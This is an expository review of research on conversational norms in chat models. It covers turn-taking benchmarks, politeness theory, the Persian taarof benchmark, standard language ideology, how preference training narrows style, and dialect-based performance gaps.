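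Real conversations don't get the best scores on tests of conversational AI models. Soltani and Boulianne (2026), in *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue*, applied a standard test to French conversations between people. In informal phone calls between Canadians, people took 1.6 seconds on average to respond to an interruption, while an English-language model took 0.3 seconds on the same recordings. The test gives faster responses better scores, so training a model to maximize its score could make it respond faster than people do.

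The French recordings also vary widely. Soltani and Boulianne looked at pauses of more than 0.7 seconds within a turn. In the Canadian calls, mostly between friends and relatives, the other person started talking during 19% of these pauses. In European French calls about hotel bookings, they did so during 4%. The two sets differ in both country and situation, so it is unclear which matters more, but a French voice model that matched one set could seem wrong in the other.

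Fukuda and colleagues compared seven English-language models with two Japanese ones, which developers had made by retraining an English model on Japanese conversations. A good model starts talking when the user has finished but not when she is only pausing. The English model that separated the two best, Moshi-RL, spoke up after 96% of finished turns and during about a quarter of pauses. One Japanese model spoke up after 84% of finished turns but also during 69% of pauses, so it often interrupted. The other spoke up after only 32% of finished turns and during 23% of pauses, so it missed most of its turns. For now, someone who talks to these models in Japanese will probably get more interruptions or more silence than someone who uses the best English ones. The results don't show that Japanese timing is inherently harder for a machine, because the recordings and the training data also differed,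 and one of the English models did almost as badly.

### How much to say

A reply can come at the right moment and still contain too much or too little. The philosopher Paul Grice set out the best-known theory of this in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that listeners assume speakers are cooperating, and he expressed this assumption as a set of maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, stay relevant and be clear.

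The maxims explain how people understand more than someone says. In one of Grice's examples, two people are planning a trip through France, and one would like to visit a friend on the way. When he asks where the friend lives, the other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is too vague for planning a route, but the listener assumes that the speaker is still cooperating and looks for a reason for the vagueness. Most likely, a more exact answer would have required a guess, so he concludes that the speaker doesn't know which town the friend lives in.

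Elinor Ochs Keenan (later Elinor Ochs, whose work on gender Cameron drew on) challenged this in *The Universality of Conversational Postulates* (1976). In the Malagasy-speaking village she studied in Madagascar, a man asked where his mother was might answer that she was either at home or at the market. The listener wouldn't normally conclude that he didn't know. News was scarce in the village, and knowing something others didn't brought prestige, so people were slow to share it. They also avoided definite statements that might later get them or someone else into trouble.

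Defenders of Grice reply that the maxims are defaults, and that departures from them still carry meaning. Keenan herself reported that villagers gave full answers when the information was unimportant or easy for anyone to get. On the defenders' view, Malagasy listeners also expect as much information as the exchange requires, but they have a different idea of how much that is. This preserves the maxim, but the maxim then predicts very little until someone finds out what a particular community expects. Keenan's example still shows that an American and a Malagasy listener can draw different conclusions from the same perfectly translated sentence.

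A developer has to decide how much information an answer needs, and that decision is often built into the scoring rules. To rate the content of replies, Fukuda and colleagues had a language model give 2 points to an answer that was relevant and responsive, and 1 point to one that was vague, generic or incomplete. The same rule applied to English and Japanese, and "at home or at the market" would presumably lose a point. Converted to percentages, one of the best English models scored 78% and the better of the two Japanese models 50%. The gap is unlikely to reflect Japanese reticence, because the test consisted of factual questions, which call for a definite answer almost anywhere, and in the published examples the Japanese models' replies had little to do with the question.

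The rule would matter more in an ordinary chat. A customer who asks why her refund is late may want the whole explanation, or a long one may sound to her like an excuse. Preference training pushes the model toward the length that most raters like, but Grice's theory gives no reason to assume that her exchange requires that length.

### What counts as polite

In the 1970s and 1980s, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed a theory of politeness intended to apply to all languages. They assumed that everyone has two kinds of "face", or public self-image. In the definitions Tannen quotes, negative face is the wish that one's actions "be unimpeded by others", and positive face is the wish that they be desirable to at least some others. Many ordinary acts threaten one of these. A request for a refund imposes on the shop, and a refusal suggests that the shop cares little about what the customer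 wants.

According to Brown and Levinson, the more serious the threat, the more effort speakers put into softening it. They expressed the seriousness $W$ of an act $x$ as a sum:

$$W_x = D + P + R_x$$

$D$ is the social distance between the speaker and the hearer, $P$ is the hearer's power over the speaker, and $R_x$ is how large an imposition the act is in that culture. When someone wants to borrow a pen from a friend, the total is low and she can just ask. If she wants a week off from a new boss, all three terms are higher, and she will probably apologize, hedge or hint. She can soften a request by showing respect for the hearer's freedom ("I know you're busy") or by stressing how close they are ("You're the only one who'd understand"). Tannen interprets the two styles at her dinner in similar terms. The New Yorkers' habits served a need for involvement, while the other guests expected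 people to respect their independence. OpenAI's "warm, empathetic" default for ChatGPT is closer to the involvement style, although its users are strangers.

Brown and Levinson's politeness theory allows for cultural differences, because communities can assign different values to its three terms: distance, power and imposition. But the Japanese linguist Sachiko Ide argued in *Formal Forms and Discernment* (1989) that it leaves out a kind of politeness. Brown and Levinson describe a speaker who chooses a strategy to achieve something. Ide pointed out that Japanese speakers must also choose verb forms that fit the relationship and the setting, much as English speakers must choose between "is" and "are". She called this discernment, a translation of the Japanese *wakimae*. Speakers must choose between plain, polite and very formal versions even of "Today is Saturday", when they are requesting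 nothing and threatening nobody's face.

The formula is meant to explain how people handle acts that threaten face, and a remark about Saturday isn't one, so it doesn't fully account for these forms. They do partly express distance and power, which are already in the formula, and Japanese speakers can switch to plain forms mid-conversation to sound closer. Ide's objection matters for chat models because a model writing in Japanese has to signal its relationship to the user as soon as it uses a verb, whereas in English it can write several sentences before doing so.

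### A test of Iranian politeness

Taarof is a Persian custom of ritual politeness. An Iranian taxi driver may say at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time," but he expects the passenger to insist on paying. A passenger who thanks him and leaves has misunderstood. People also decline offers before accepting them, play down compliments and give up the better seat. In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models handle taarof correctly.

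The benchmark consists of 450 short role-play scenarios set in Iran. Each one gives the model the setting, both speakers' roles and what the user has just said, and the model has to reply. The scenarios and the expected behavior came from academic and cultural sources, GPT-4 added variations, and five native speakers reviewed them all. Persian norms call for taarof in about 70% of the scenarios. In the rest, it would be wrong, as when an employee brings special tea for everyone and the chief executive should accept it because declining could seem disrespectful. GPT-4 judged whether each reply did what the scenario called for, and it agreed with human judgments in 94% of a sample of 50.

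The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3 8B, and gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people. Eleven were native Persian speakers, eleven were heritage speakers, who had a family connection to the language, and eleven were not Iranian.

| Who replied | Correct when taarof was expected | Correct when it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 82% | 91% |
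| Heritage speakers | 60% | 87% |
| Non-Iranians | 42% | 82% |
| Five models, in English | 34% to 42% | 76% to 93% |

The models did about as well as people who didn't know the custom. The difference between the columns suggests that they default to a direct style, which happens to be correct when taarof is out of place. They weren't rude by general standards. Software that classifies text by politeness rated 84% of Llama 3's replies as polite, but only 42% of its replies met Persian expectations. A developer who measured politeness with such software would miss the problem.

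Prompting in Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 37% to 69% on the scenarios that call for taarof, and GPT-4o's by 33 points. The models had evidently learned more about the custom than their English replies showed, but the prompt's language influenced which manners they used. Telling the larger models in English that the scene was in Iran made almost no difference. This puts Iranians who write in English at a disadvantage, since their norms don't necessarily change with the language.

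Gohari Sadr and colleagues then tried to teach the custom to Llama 3 8B, using English scenarios. The model initially scored 37% on the test scenarios that call for taarof. Twelve examples in the prompt raised this to 58%, supervised fine-tuning to 59%, and DPO to 79%, close to the native speakers' score. The DPO model also improved from 63% to 70% where taarof was out of place, so it hadn't just learned to refuse everything. The training set had only 532 examples. DPO's effect depends on what the preferred answers contain. In the dialect experiments it made models match their users less, but here it taught a norm that the model had mostly lacked.

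The 79% may somewhat overstate the model's skill. GPT-4 wrote many of the training answers and also judged the results, so the model could have gained partly by learning to write answers that GPT-4 scores highly. Each scenario also ends after one reply, while real taarof is a series of offers and refusals, and the hard part is knowing when to stop. The five models are also much older and weaker than those of late 2026, which may do better without special training.

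Some replies were correct for the wrong reasons. GPT-4o met expectations in 44% of scenarios when the user was a woman and 31% when the user was a man, although the expected behavior was the same. It sometimes insisted on paying for a woman's dinner because the man customarily pays, although nobody had told it that it was a man. The non-Iranian participants used similar reasoning.

It is more important for a chatbot to recognize polite refusals from its users than to make them itself, since few people want a chatbot to decline their requests twice before it helps them. If a shop offers to replace a pair of boots and an Iranian customer answers that she couldn't possibly put them to the trouble, she may be waiting for the shop to insist, but a chatbot that takes her at her word will close the case.

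Researchers have begun to cover more norms at once. For *NormGenesis*, Hong, Choi and Kim (2025) used GPT-4.1 to write 10,800 conversations in English, Chinese and Korean that follow a norm, break it, or break it and then repair the damage, across twelve areas such as apologies, compliments and requests. GPT-4.1's English drafts were generally fluent, but its Korean and Chinese ones often had the wrong tone or honorifics, so the team had it revise them using hand-picked examples. Repair is useful to teach because no model will get every user's norms right, but it can learn to detect when it has offended someone and apologize in a way that suits that person.

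However, this method can also reduce a nation to a single style. Hong and colleagues listed ten norms per area for each language, and they acknowledge that "English" in their data means the United States, not Britain or Australia. A language model drafted the Korean norms from survey answers about values, and the team adapted existing English and Chinese norms to align with them. Native speakers or cultural experts then checked the results. Such a list can stop a model from using American manners in Korean, but it leaves out differences of age, region and class within Korea, as do the national averages in the ten-country chatbot experiment. Even on taarof, which Iranians know well, native Persian speakers departed from the expected answer 18% of the time. A model that learns the list too well may treat a Korean teenager as if they followed every norm on it.

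### Different norms within one language

Conversational norms can differ even between people who grew up in the same place and speak the same dialect. Many autistic people, for example, communicate more directly and literally than most non-autistic people. Non-autistic listeners may find this rude, while other autistic people often prefer it. Psychologists have traditionally treated the resulting difficulties as a deficit in the autistic person. In 2012, the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, proposed that they are a "double empathy problem", in which each side fails to understand the other. *The social self* quotes his definition, a "disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors". According to *Do you feel me?*, Milton originally based the idea on his own experience, anecdotes and a small amount of interview-style research.

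The psychologist Catherine Crompton and her colleagues tested Milton's idea with a version of the game of telephone, in which a story was retold from person to person along a chain of eight. Some chains were entirely autistic, some were entirely non-autistic, and some alternated between the two. The autistic chains retained as much detail as the non-autistic ones, and the mixed chains lost detail fastest, as Milton's idea predicts. If autistic people were simply worse at communicating, the autistic chains should have lost the most. Participants also reported better rapport with people of their own group. But the study had only 72 participants, so there were very few chains of each type.

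Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the experiment with 311 people at three universities in Britain and the United States. They used chains of six and tested a factual text as well as the fictional story. This time, the mixed chains did no worse than the others. The data favored a model with no difference between types of chain by about 8 to 1 for the story and 125 to 1 for the factual text. The autistic chains again passed on about as much as the non-autistic ones overall, although they lost details of the story slightly faster, which the researchers had not predicted.

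The rapport ratings also supported Milton's idea less than before. On a scale from 0 to 500, people who retold the texts rated their rapport 36 points higher in non-autistic chains than in mixed ones, but about the same in autistic chains as in mixed ones. Rapport was somewhat higher when people knew whether the others in their chain were autistic, by about 20 points among listeners.

The larger experiment is better evidence than the original one, and it counts against the claim that information generally gets lost between autistic and non-autistic people. It is weaker evidence about conversational norms, because participants retold a text in one direction and never had to take a hint, refuse a request or judge when it was their turn. Crompton and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversation might still cause difficulties that did not show up in this task, and that some autistic participants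 may have worked hard to fit in.

Research on rapport gives more direct evidence that norms differ. *Communication in Autistic Adults* reports that more eye contact and more backchannels, such as "mm-hm", go with higher rapport in non-autistic pairs, while less of both predicts higher rapport in autistic pairs. The tests of voice models that Soltani and Boulianne used give higher scores for more frequent backchannels. A developer who follows those scores to make an assistant sound more human may make it less pleasant for some autistic users, including those who speak the dialect it was trained on. However, the rapport finding comes from conversations between people, and users may not want the same things from a machine.

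## How one manner of speaking becomes the default, and whether it can be neutral

A default is what a system does when nobody has asked for anything else. A chat model has to have one, because even its first reply to a stranger must be in some variety of language, at some length and with some degree of warmth.

Linguists call a form "unmarked" when people take it as ordinary and draw no conclusions from it. In the United States "color" is unmarked, while "colour" may make a reader wonder whether the writer is British. In London it is the other way round. A developer can therefore choose a model's default, but whether people find it unmarked depends on what they are used to. Many Americans would hear "I'm sorry the zipper keeps sticking" as English with no dialect, though it follows the rules of one variety just as "the zipper be sticking" follows those of another.

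### Why the standard sounds like no dialect

Milroy (2001), in *Language ideologies and the consequences of standardization*, defines standardization as imposing uniformity on a class of objects, which need not be words. Milroy (2007) compares languages with weights and measures, which became uniform as capitalism and large-scale trade grew. Medieval varieties of a language differed widely. Uniformity is especially useful in legal, commercial and official documents, which must be clear and unambiguous.

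According to Milroy, the long drive toward uniformity also spread standard language ideology, the belief that one variety is correct and neutral and that others are errors or departures from it. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition usually credited to the linguist Rosina Lippi-Green, which describes the ideology as a "bias toward an abstracted, idealized, and homogeneous spoken language", with the goal of suppressing variation.

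Smith and colleagues hold that no real community speaks the standard, but they also describe SAE as reflecting norms associated with middle-class white men. Both can be true if nobody speaks the standard exactly but some people grow up speaking much closer to it than others. A child whose parents talk roughly like her schoolbooks has to change her speech less than one who grew up with habitual "be".

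ChatGPT's own variation follows the same line between correct and incorrect. For *Does ChatGPT have sociolinguistic competence?* (2024), the linguist Daniel Duncan had it generate interviews of the kind researchers use to study dialects, and examined seven grammatical features. Where one of two forms is wrong by schoolbook rules, ChatGPT produced almost no variation. Where both are acceptable, as in "I think that it's broken" and "I think it's broken", it dropped "that" about as often as people do. But it failed to adjust that rate properly to the social characteristics of the speaker it was imitating.

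Flores and Rosa (2015), in *Undoing Appropriateness*, argue that listeners can perceive racialized speakers as deviant even when these speakers use forms that pass as normal, or even innovative, from privileged white people. In a passage quoted in the blog post *pragmatics raciolinguistically*, they want to challenge how a "white listening subject" interprets such speakers instead of trying to correct the speakers. Suppose the customer with the sticking zipper phones the shop and complains in flawless Standard English. A clerk who has decided from her voice that she is Black may still hear mistakes. If Flores and Rosa are right, a developer can't show that a reply is neutral by checking its grammar, because the same sentence may go unnoticed from one speaker and stand out from another.

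### What AI-generated text adds

Smith and colleagues looked in published research on language models for each of four processes that sociolinguists say keep a standard in place.

Legitimation makes one variety seem correct. Models contribute to it by answering in SAE whatever variety the user writes in. People tend to trust automated output too much, so they may take these answers as examples of good English. Models often serve speakers of other varieties less well, which gives those speakers a reason to write in SAE, a practice Smith and colleagues call digital code-switching. This could reinforce itself, because the more people switch, the less dialect developers will find in their users' messages.

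A model stereotypes speakers when it caricatures their way of speaking, but even a good imitation can be appropriation. Smith and colleagues give the example of a popular "Gen Z Translator" built on ChatGPT, which promises youth slang and frequently produces African American English (AAE). It presents expressions that Black communities created as the speech of a generation. Good imitations would also help outsiders pose as members of a community, as Russian accounts have already done online by pretending to be Black Americans.

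A developer could avoid both dangers by keeping the model to Standard English, but this leads to the fourth process, erasure, because people who want an answer in their own variety can't get one. Each policy avoids one harm but risks another, and Smith and colleagues conclude that no single behavior is correct for a general-purpose chatbot. They are more concerned that a few companies make the choice for everyone.

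Smith and colleagues review evidence of uneven strength. Researchers have measured how models default to the standard, but the social consequences are mostly extrapolated from studies of people. For example, the review cites research on Black students who feel compelled to adopt SAE in class, which affects their achievement and how they see themselves. A teacher grades those students and they can't leave, whereas a chatbot has no such power over most of its users. But some people now exchange more messages with a chatbot than they ever did with a teacher, so the classroom research can't establish how large a chatbot's effect is.

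### How many raters become one voice

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites two projects in which trained raters disagreed with one another or with the researchers in 23% and 37% of comparisons. A model trained on such raters' choices can still end up speaking in nearly a single manner, as the earlier example of the refused refund showed. How uniform it becomes depends on how large a majority prefers that manner and how strongly training penalizes departures from the starting model.

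Suppose 80% of raters always prefer chatty replies (style A) and 20% always prefer reserved ones (style B). A reward model that fits these choices has to give A a higher score than B by some gap $\Delta$ that predicts an 80% win rate:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}} = 0.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e^{\Delta} = 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

In reinforcement learning, the penalty is a weight $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best trade-off between score and penalty, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score. Dividing the result for A by the result for B gives the odds:

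$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(B)} \times e^{\Delta/\beta} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(B)} \times 4^{1/\beta}$$

The weight $\beta$ therefore acts as an exponent on the raters' majority. The results below assume that the model starts out equally likely to use either style.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Odds of A over B | Share of replies in style B |
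|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 5.9% |
| 0.2 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 0.0001% |

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the style preferred by a fifth of the raters appears in about one reply in a million. With no penalty, even a 51% majority would be enough to eliminate the other style.

A weight of 1 preserves the raters' split only if the model starts from even odds. A model that favored A by 9 to 1 would end at 36 to 1, while one that favored B by 9 to 1 would end at 4 to 9 and use the majority's preferred style in only 31% of replies. Xiao and colleagues found that the starting odds are rarely even in practice. When they drew two answers to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B, the model often gave nearly all the probability to one of them, perhaps because longer answers are less probable. They propose a different penalty that would keep the raters' proportions.

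If 80% of users prefer style A and 20% prefer style B, a model that used the styles in those proportions, without knowing whom it was talking to, would suit a random user 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while one that always used A would suit them 80% of the time. So if a model has to treat all users alike, a single style is the better choice by this measure, but the people who prefer B never get the style they want. Avoiding this requires finding out which users prefer which style.

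A reward model can do this to some extent, because it scores each answer together with the user's message. If people who like reserved replies also wrote recognizably different messages, and raters judged the replies by those writers' taste, the model could learn to favor reserved replies to such messages. However, raters mostly judge replies to other people's messages, and few of the messages are in dialect. The scores also don't show why opinion was split. The gap is ln 4 whether a fifth of raters always want B or all raters want B a fifth of the time, but only in the first case is there a group that nearly always gets the reply it doesn't want.

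Real training rarely goes this far, but tuned models do lose variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarizes a study that traced the loss to preference training. Supervised fine-tuning had preserved variety, but after preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions in one benchmark got answers that all meant the same thing. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), tuned models told to choose evenly among several options picked the same one in more than 94% of calls. These results concern what models answer. The closest evidence on manner of speaking is that Kou and colleagues found models matched informal register and British spelling less after DPO.

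### Whose taste the raters supply

Companies publish little about their raters. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, gives one of the fuller accounts. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, to write example answers and rank the model's answers. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions. If a contractor in Manila ranked a curt reply low, she may have been following either her own taste or those instructions.

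The people who write such rules are a different group from the people who apply them. Smith and colleagues note that the leading Western developers are mostly based in the United States, and that their staff and leadership skew white and male. They claim only that a uniform group is more likely to overlook a preference for SAE, not that these facts alone produce it.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) write that raters typically live in the Global South. One of their sources is a 2023 Time report that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour. Those workers were helping to make ChatGPT less toxic, which is a different job from choosing the better of two polite answers, so the report is only indirect evidence about who shaped how it speaks.

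The best-known attempt to trace a model's style to its raters concerns the word "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million scientific abstracts and found that "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. They identified 21 such words, including "intricate" and "underscores", that had spiked without an obvious cause and that ChatGPT used more than scientists did. The journalist Alex Hern had suggested in the Guardian that these words might be more common in the English of the people, for example in Nigeria, who rate the model's answers.

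Juzek and Ward checked this in the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from many countries, and found no variety in which the 21 words were especially common. This is only weak evidence against the Nigerian explanation, because the corpus has only about a million words for most varieties. In scientific abstracts from 2020, all forms of "delve" occurred about once per million words, so at that rate a national sample would contain about one example. Nigerians could use the word several times as often as other people without the difference being noticeable.

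There is better evidence that raters' choices have some effect. In the 2025 study, Juzek and Ward had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 abstracts. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 times for the base version. They then generated pairs of abstracts with the same content, one with many of the words that tuning had made more common and one with few. They showed these pairs to 400 people in countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, about 90% of them African. Participants preferred the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

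That preference is too small for a reader to notice in a single rater. But by the formula above, with a weight of 0.1, a 52.4% majority would raise the favored version's share from 50% to about 72%. A slight preference can therefore have a clear effect on a model if many raters share it.

The experiment doesn't show that the taste is African, because Juzek and Ward had no comparison group from Britain or the United States. They list other possible explanations. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all of the overused words were becoming more common before ChatGPT existed. Rushed raters may also take an impressive word as a sign of quality instead of reading the text. The experiment tests this poorly because Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 participants, mostly for failing attention checks or answering too fast. The pattern also didn't hold for every word. Participants preferred the abstract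 containing "nuanced" only 46.6% of the time, possibly because they had come to associate the word with AI. An earlier test with 201 people in India was inconclusive.

Juzek and Ward point out that if raters in the Global South are shaping the language of these products, the usual direction of influence is reversed, though these workers have little economic power. It would also be too simple to say that a model talks like its American owners. But raters seem to influence only the choice among standard forms such as "delve", since they seldom see answers written in anything else.

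### Can a human-sounding default be neutral?

The case against a single human-sounding default has five steps:

1. All talk follows some conversational norms.
2. Training a model toward one human-likeness target selects some norms over others.
3. The selection favors some social groups.
4. Calling the result "human" presents those groups' norms as everyone's.
5. This wrongs the people whose norms are missing.

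All talk seems to follow norms, but many of those norms are shared. Speakers of all ten languages that Stivers and colleagues recorded avoided both talking at once and leaving silences, and people everywhere dislike getting an answer to a different question. A developer could try to train a model only on shared norms, which would leave nobody out but would settle only part of the model's behavior. For example, people may agree that a refusal should be considerate, but a shop's chatbot still has to choose between a brief apology and a long explanation, and customers disagree about which is considerate.

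Another reply is that the default hardly matters if models adapt to their users. They can adapt, as GPT-4.5's slangy persona and OLMo-2-7B's replies in AAE showed, but both needed explicit instructions. Users whose habits match the default get what they want without asking, while others have to know what to ask for and be willing to describe themselves to a machine. Better adaptation would shrink this difference, perhaps to a slightly awkward first reply. The objection could therefore hold in the future, which is a reason to measure adaptation separately for each group.

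A third possibility is that a chat model's voice belongs to nobody. People rarely pack their messages with participial clauses and "delve", so a recognizable machine voice might be equally foreign to everyone. If so, critics would be wrong that the selection favors some groups. But they have a strong case about dialect, because even an odd machine voice uses the grammar and spelling of a particular variety, nearly always SAE. Their case about other differences is patchy. There is little evidence that models copy women's speech in particular, and people in India and Nigeria rated GPT-4o as more humanlike than Americans did.

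A chatbot with a machine voice would also not need to be called human. The word may be harmless anyway, because a company that promises a "more human" chatbot usually means a less stiff one, not one that talks like all of humanity. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model could achieve the neutrality of a "view from nowhere". In a Turing test, judging the machine to be human means judging a real person to be the machine, but the label's effect in ordinary products is unknown. Only an experiment could show that people think less of their own speech after using a chatbot whose maker calls it human or natural. A developer can easily avoid the problem by naming the language variety, as OpenAI did when it offered a voice in Mexican Spanish.

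The most serious defense accepts that the selection is uneven but argues that it is justified because a common standard lets strangers understand each other. A Scottish customer and a Nigerian customer can read the same refund policy without learning each other's dialect. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the traditional case for a standard, which also includes easier administration and access to education. They answer that these benefits have always been unevenly distributed, and that people don't all need to converge on one norm when a machine can translate.

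The defense is stronger for some texts than for others. A refund policy has thousands of readers, so uniform wording saves trouble and prevents disputes. A chat reply usually has one reader, but people also forward replies to relatives, paste them into letters and use them to practice English. A user who writes in dialect may want Standard English for these purposes, so a developer who doesn't know what a reply is for has some reason to start with the standard. This reasoning supports standard grammar more than standard manners, because British and Indian readers can understand each other without using the same number of exclamation marks.

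Even where the defense fails, being left out of a default isn't automatically a wrong. Someone who would have preferred a drier tone has lost very little. The argument's conclusion follows only if there is a further harm, such as the model misunderstanding certain people, rating them lower or giving them reason to feel that their speech is defective. The five steps place a burden of proof on developers, who can't claim that their default is simply how humans talk, but the steps don't establish that anyone has been harmed.

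### Do defaults spread to users?

One possible harm is that people start to write like the model. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans, all of whom had lived in one country their whole lives. Participants wrote four short texts in English, three about their favorite food, a celebrity, and a festival or holiday, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half wrote unaided. When the others paused, they saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with the tab key.

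In a preliminary check, the researchers gave GPT-4o the added instruction "Give American suggestions", and the model behaved much as it had without it. It offered Western examples until the writer's own text supplied an Indian context. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The unlabeled default was practically the same as an American one, which is what critics mean when they say that one group's norms are treated as everyone's.

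Agarwal and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 when both wrote unaided and 0.54 when both had suggestions. Texts also became more alike within each country. To measure how far each group had moved toward the other, the researchers compared aided writers from one country with unaided writers from the other. Suggestions moved Indians' writing toward the Americans' unaided style by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' writing toward the Indians' by 0.12.

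They also trained a simple classifier to guess a writer's country. It was right for 90.6% of unaided texts and 83.5% of aided ones. For the emails alone, which had no dishes or festivals that could reveal the writer's country, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Since 55% of the aided writers were Indian, always guessing "Indian" would have done nearly as well. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, because suggestions didn't significantly reduce Indian writers' errors.

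Some of the loss is visible in the texts. One participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family at Diwali, lighting earthen lamps and honoring cows. Another, who had suggestions, wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", largely in GPT-4o's words. Three Indians with suggestions named sushi as their favorite food, but none without suggestions did. But Christmas was hardly more popular among Indians with suggestions (5 of 36) than among those without (3 of 24), so people did resist the suggestions when they had a strong preference.

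The suggestions almost certainly made the texts more alike, but the evidence that they made them more Western is weaker. The two shifts of 0.22 and 0.12 are both small, and Agarwal and colleagues report no test of the difference between them. Their significance tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although 118 people wrote them all, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The Indians also relied more on the model, which supplied 53% of their text and 42% of the Americans'. Agarwal and colleagues count this reliance as part of the effect, which is right for the finished texts, but some of the Indians' larger shift could come from the amount of help rather than its style. Both groups may have been moving toward GPT-4o's own manner, which happened to be closer to the Americans'.

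The suggestions cut the time per text by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Indians gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted, and they edited suggestions in slightly more of their texts. The time saved gives a writer in a hurry good reason to accept the default even if it doesn't sound like her.

None of this shows a lasting change in how anyone writes. When a model supplies half of a text, the text will resemble the model's writing, and Agarwal and colleagues didn't ask participants to write again without help. Likewise, the rise of "delves" in scientific abstracts shows that a model's vocabulary can reach print on a large scale, but not whether scientists have started using the word themselves or only left it in text a model wrote.

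## Fairness: unequal service and unequal judgement

A person whose way of speaking is missing from a model's default may also suffer more serious harms. If the shop's chatbot misreads "the zipper be sticking" as a single incident rather than a recurring fault and turns the customer down, she has received worse service than someone who described the fault in Standard English. If the shop also uses a language model to flag suspicious refund requests, and the model rates her as less honest because of her grammar, the shop may make a worse decision about her. And if the chatbot answers in a clumsy imitation of African American English (AAE), she may find it demeaning even if she gets her refund.

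These complaints need separate evidence, but most of the studies share a limitation. They vary the user's language and keep the model's conversational style fixed, so they can show that a model treats speakers unequally, but not that making it sound human is the cause. To test that, researchers would have to train one copy of a model to sound more human, leave another unchanged, and compare how each treats speakers of different dialects. Çalık and Akkuş had such pairs and found that the friendlier versions followed instructions less well, but they didn't check whether the decline was greater for some users than for others.

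### Worse answers to the same question

Yang tested eight models on about 1,200 problems in programming, logic, mathematics and planning, each written in both Standard American English (SAE) and AAE. The table shows the results when the models could reason step by step before answering.

| Model | Correct in SAE | Correct in AAE | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 35% |
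| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 34% |
| Qwen 3, larger version | 92.3% | 87.9% | 57% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 17% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.9% | 59.7% | 12% |

All eight models did worse in African American English (AAE) than in Standard English, whether or not they could reason before answering, though the smallest gaps could be due to chance. Better models didn't reliably have smaller gaps. Because they make few mistakes in Standard English, a gap of three or four points also means a larger relative increase in errors than it does for weaker models. GPT-5.5 got about a third more problems wrong in AAE.

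One possible cause is the software that splits text into tokens. It keeps common spellings whole and breaks up rarer ones, so "building" may be one token and "buildin'" three. In a set of tweets, Yang found that AAE took 0.07 more tokens per word than SAE versions of the same tweets. That would add about seven tokens to a 100-word complaint, a trivial cost to anyone who pays by the token. Token counts are also a poor guide to the quality of service. Yang's rule-generated Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer tokens than SAE, yet speakers of both varieties were among those who rated ChatGPT's replies worse in the study by Fleisig and colleagues.

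To test whether the splitting causes the errors, Yang made nine smaller models read the problems one character at a time. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so the way the software splits words when a model is in use can't be the main cause.

Unfamiliar spelling doesn't seem to explain the gap either. In another test, rewriting the problems in AAE lowered the models' accuracy by 3.09 points, while translation into other languages and random typing errors, including the deletion of 15% of the characters, lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.23 points. But rewriting a logic problem can accidentally make it ambiguous, which a typing error usually doesn't do. Yang used software to check that the AAE and Standard English versions of two other collections of text had the same meaning, but didn't use it on these problems. People also rarely write programming exercises in AAE,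 so the size of the gap in everyday requests may be different.

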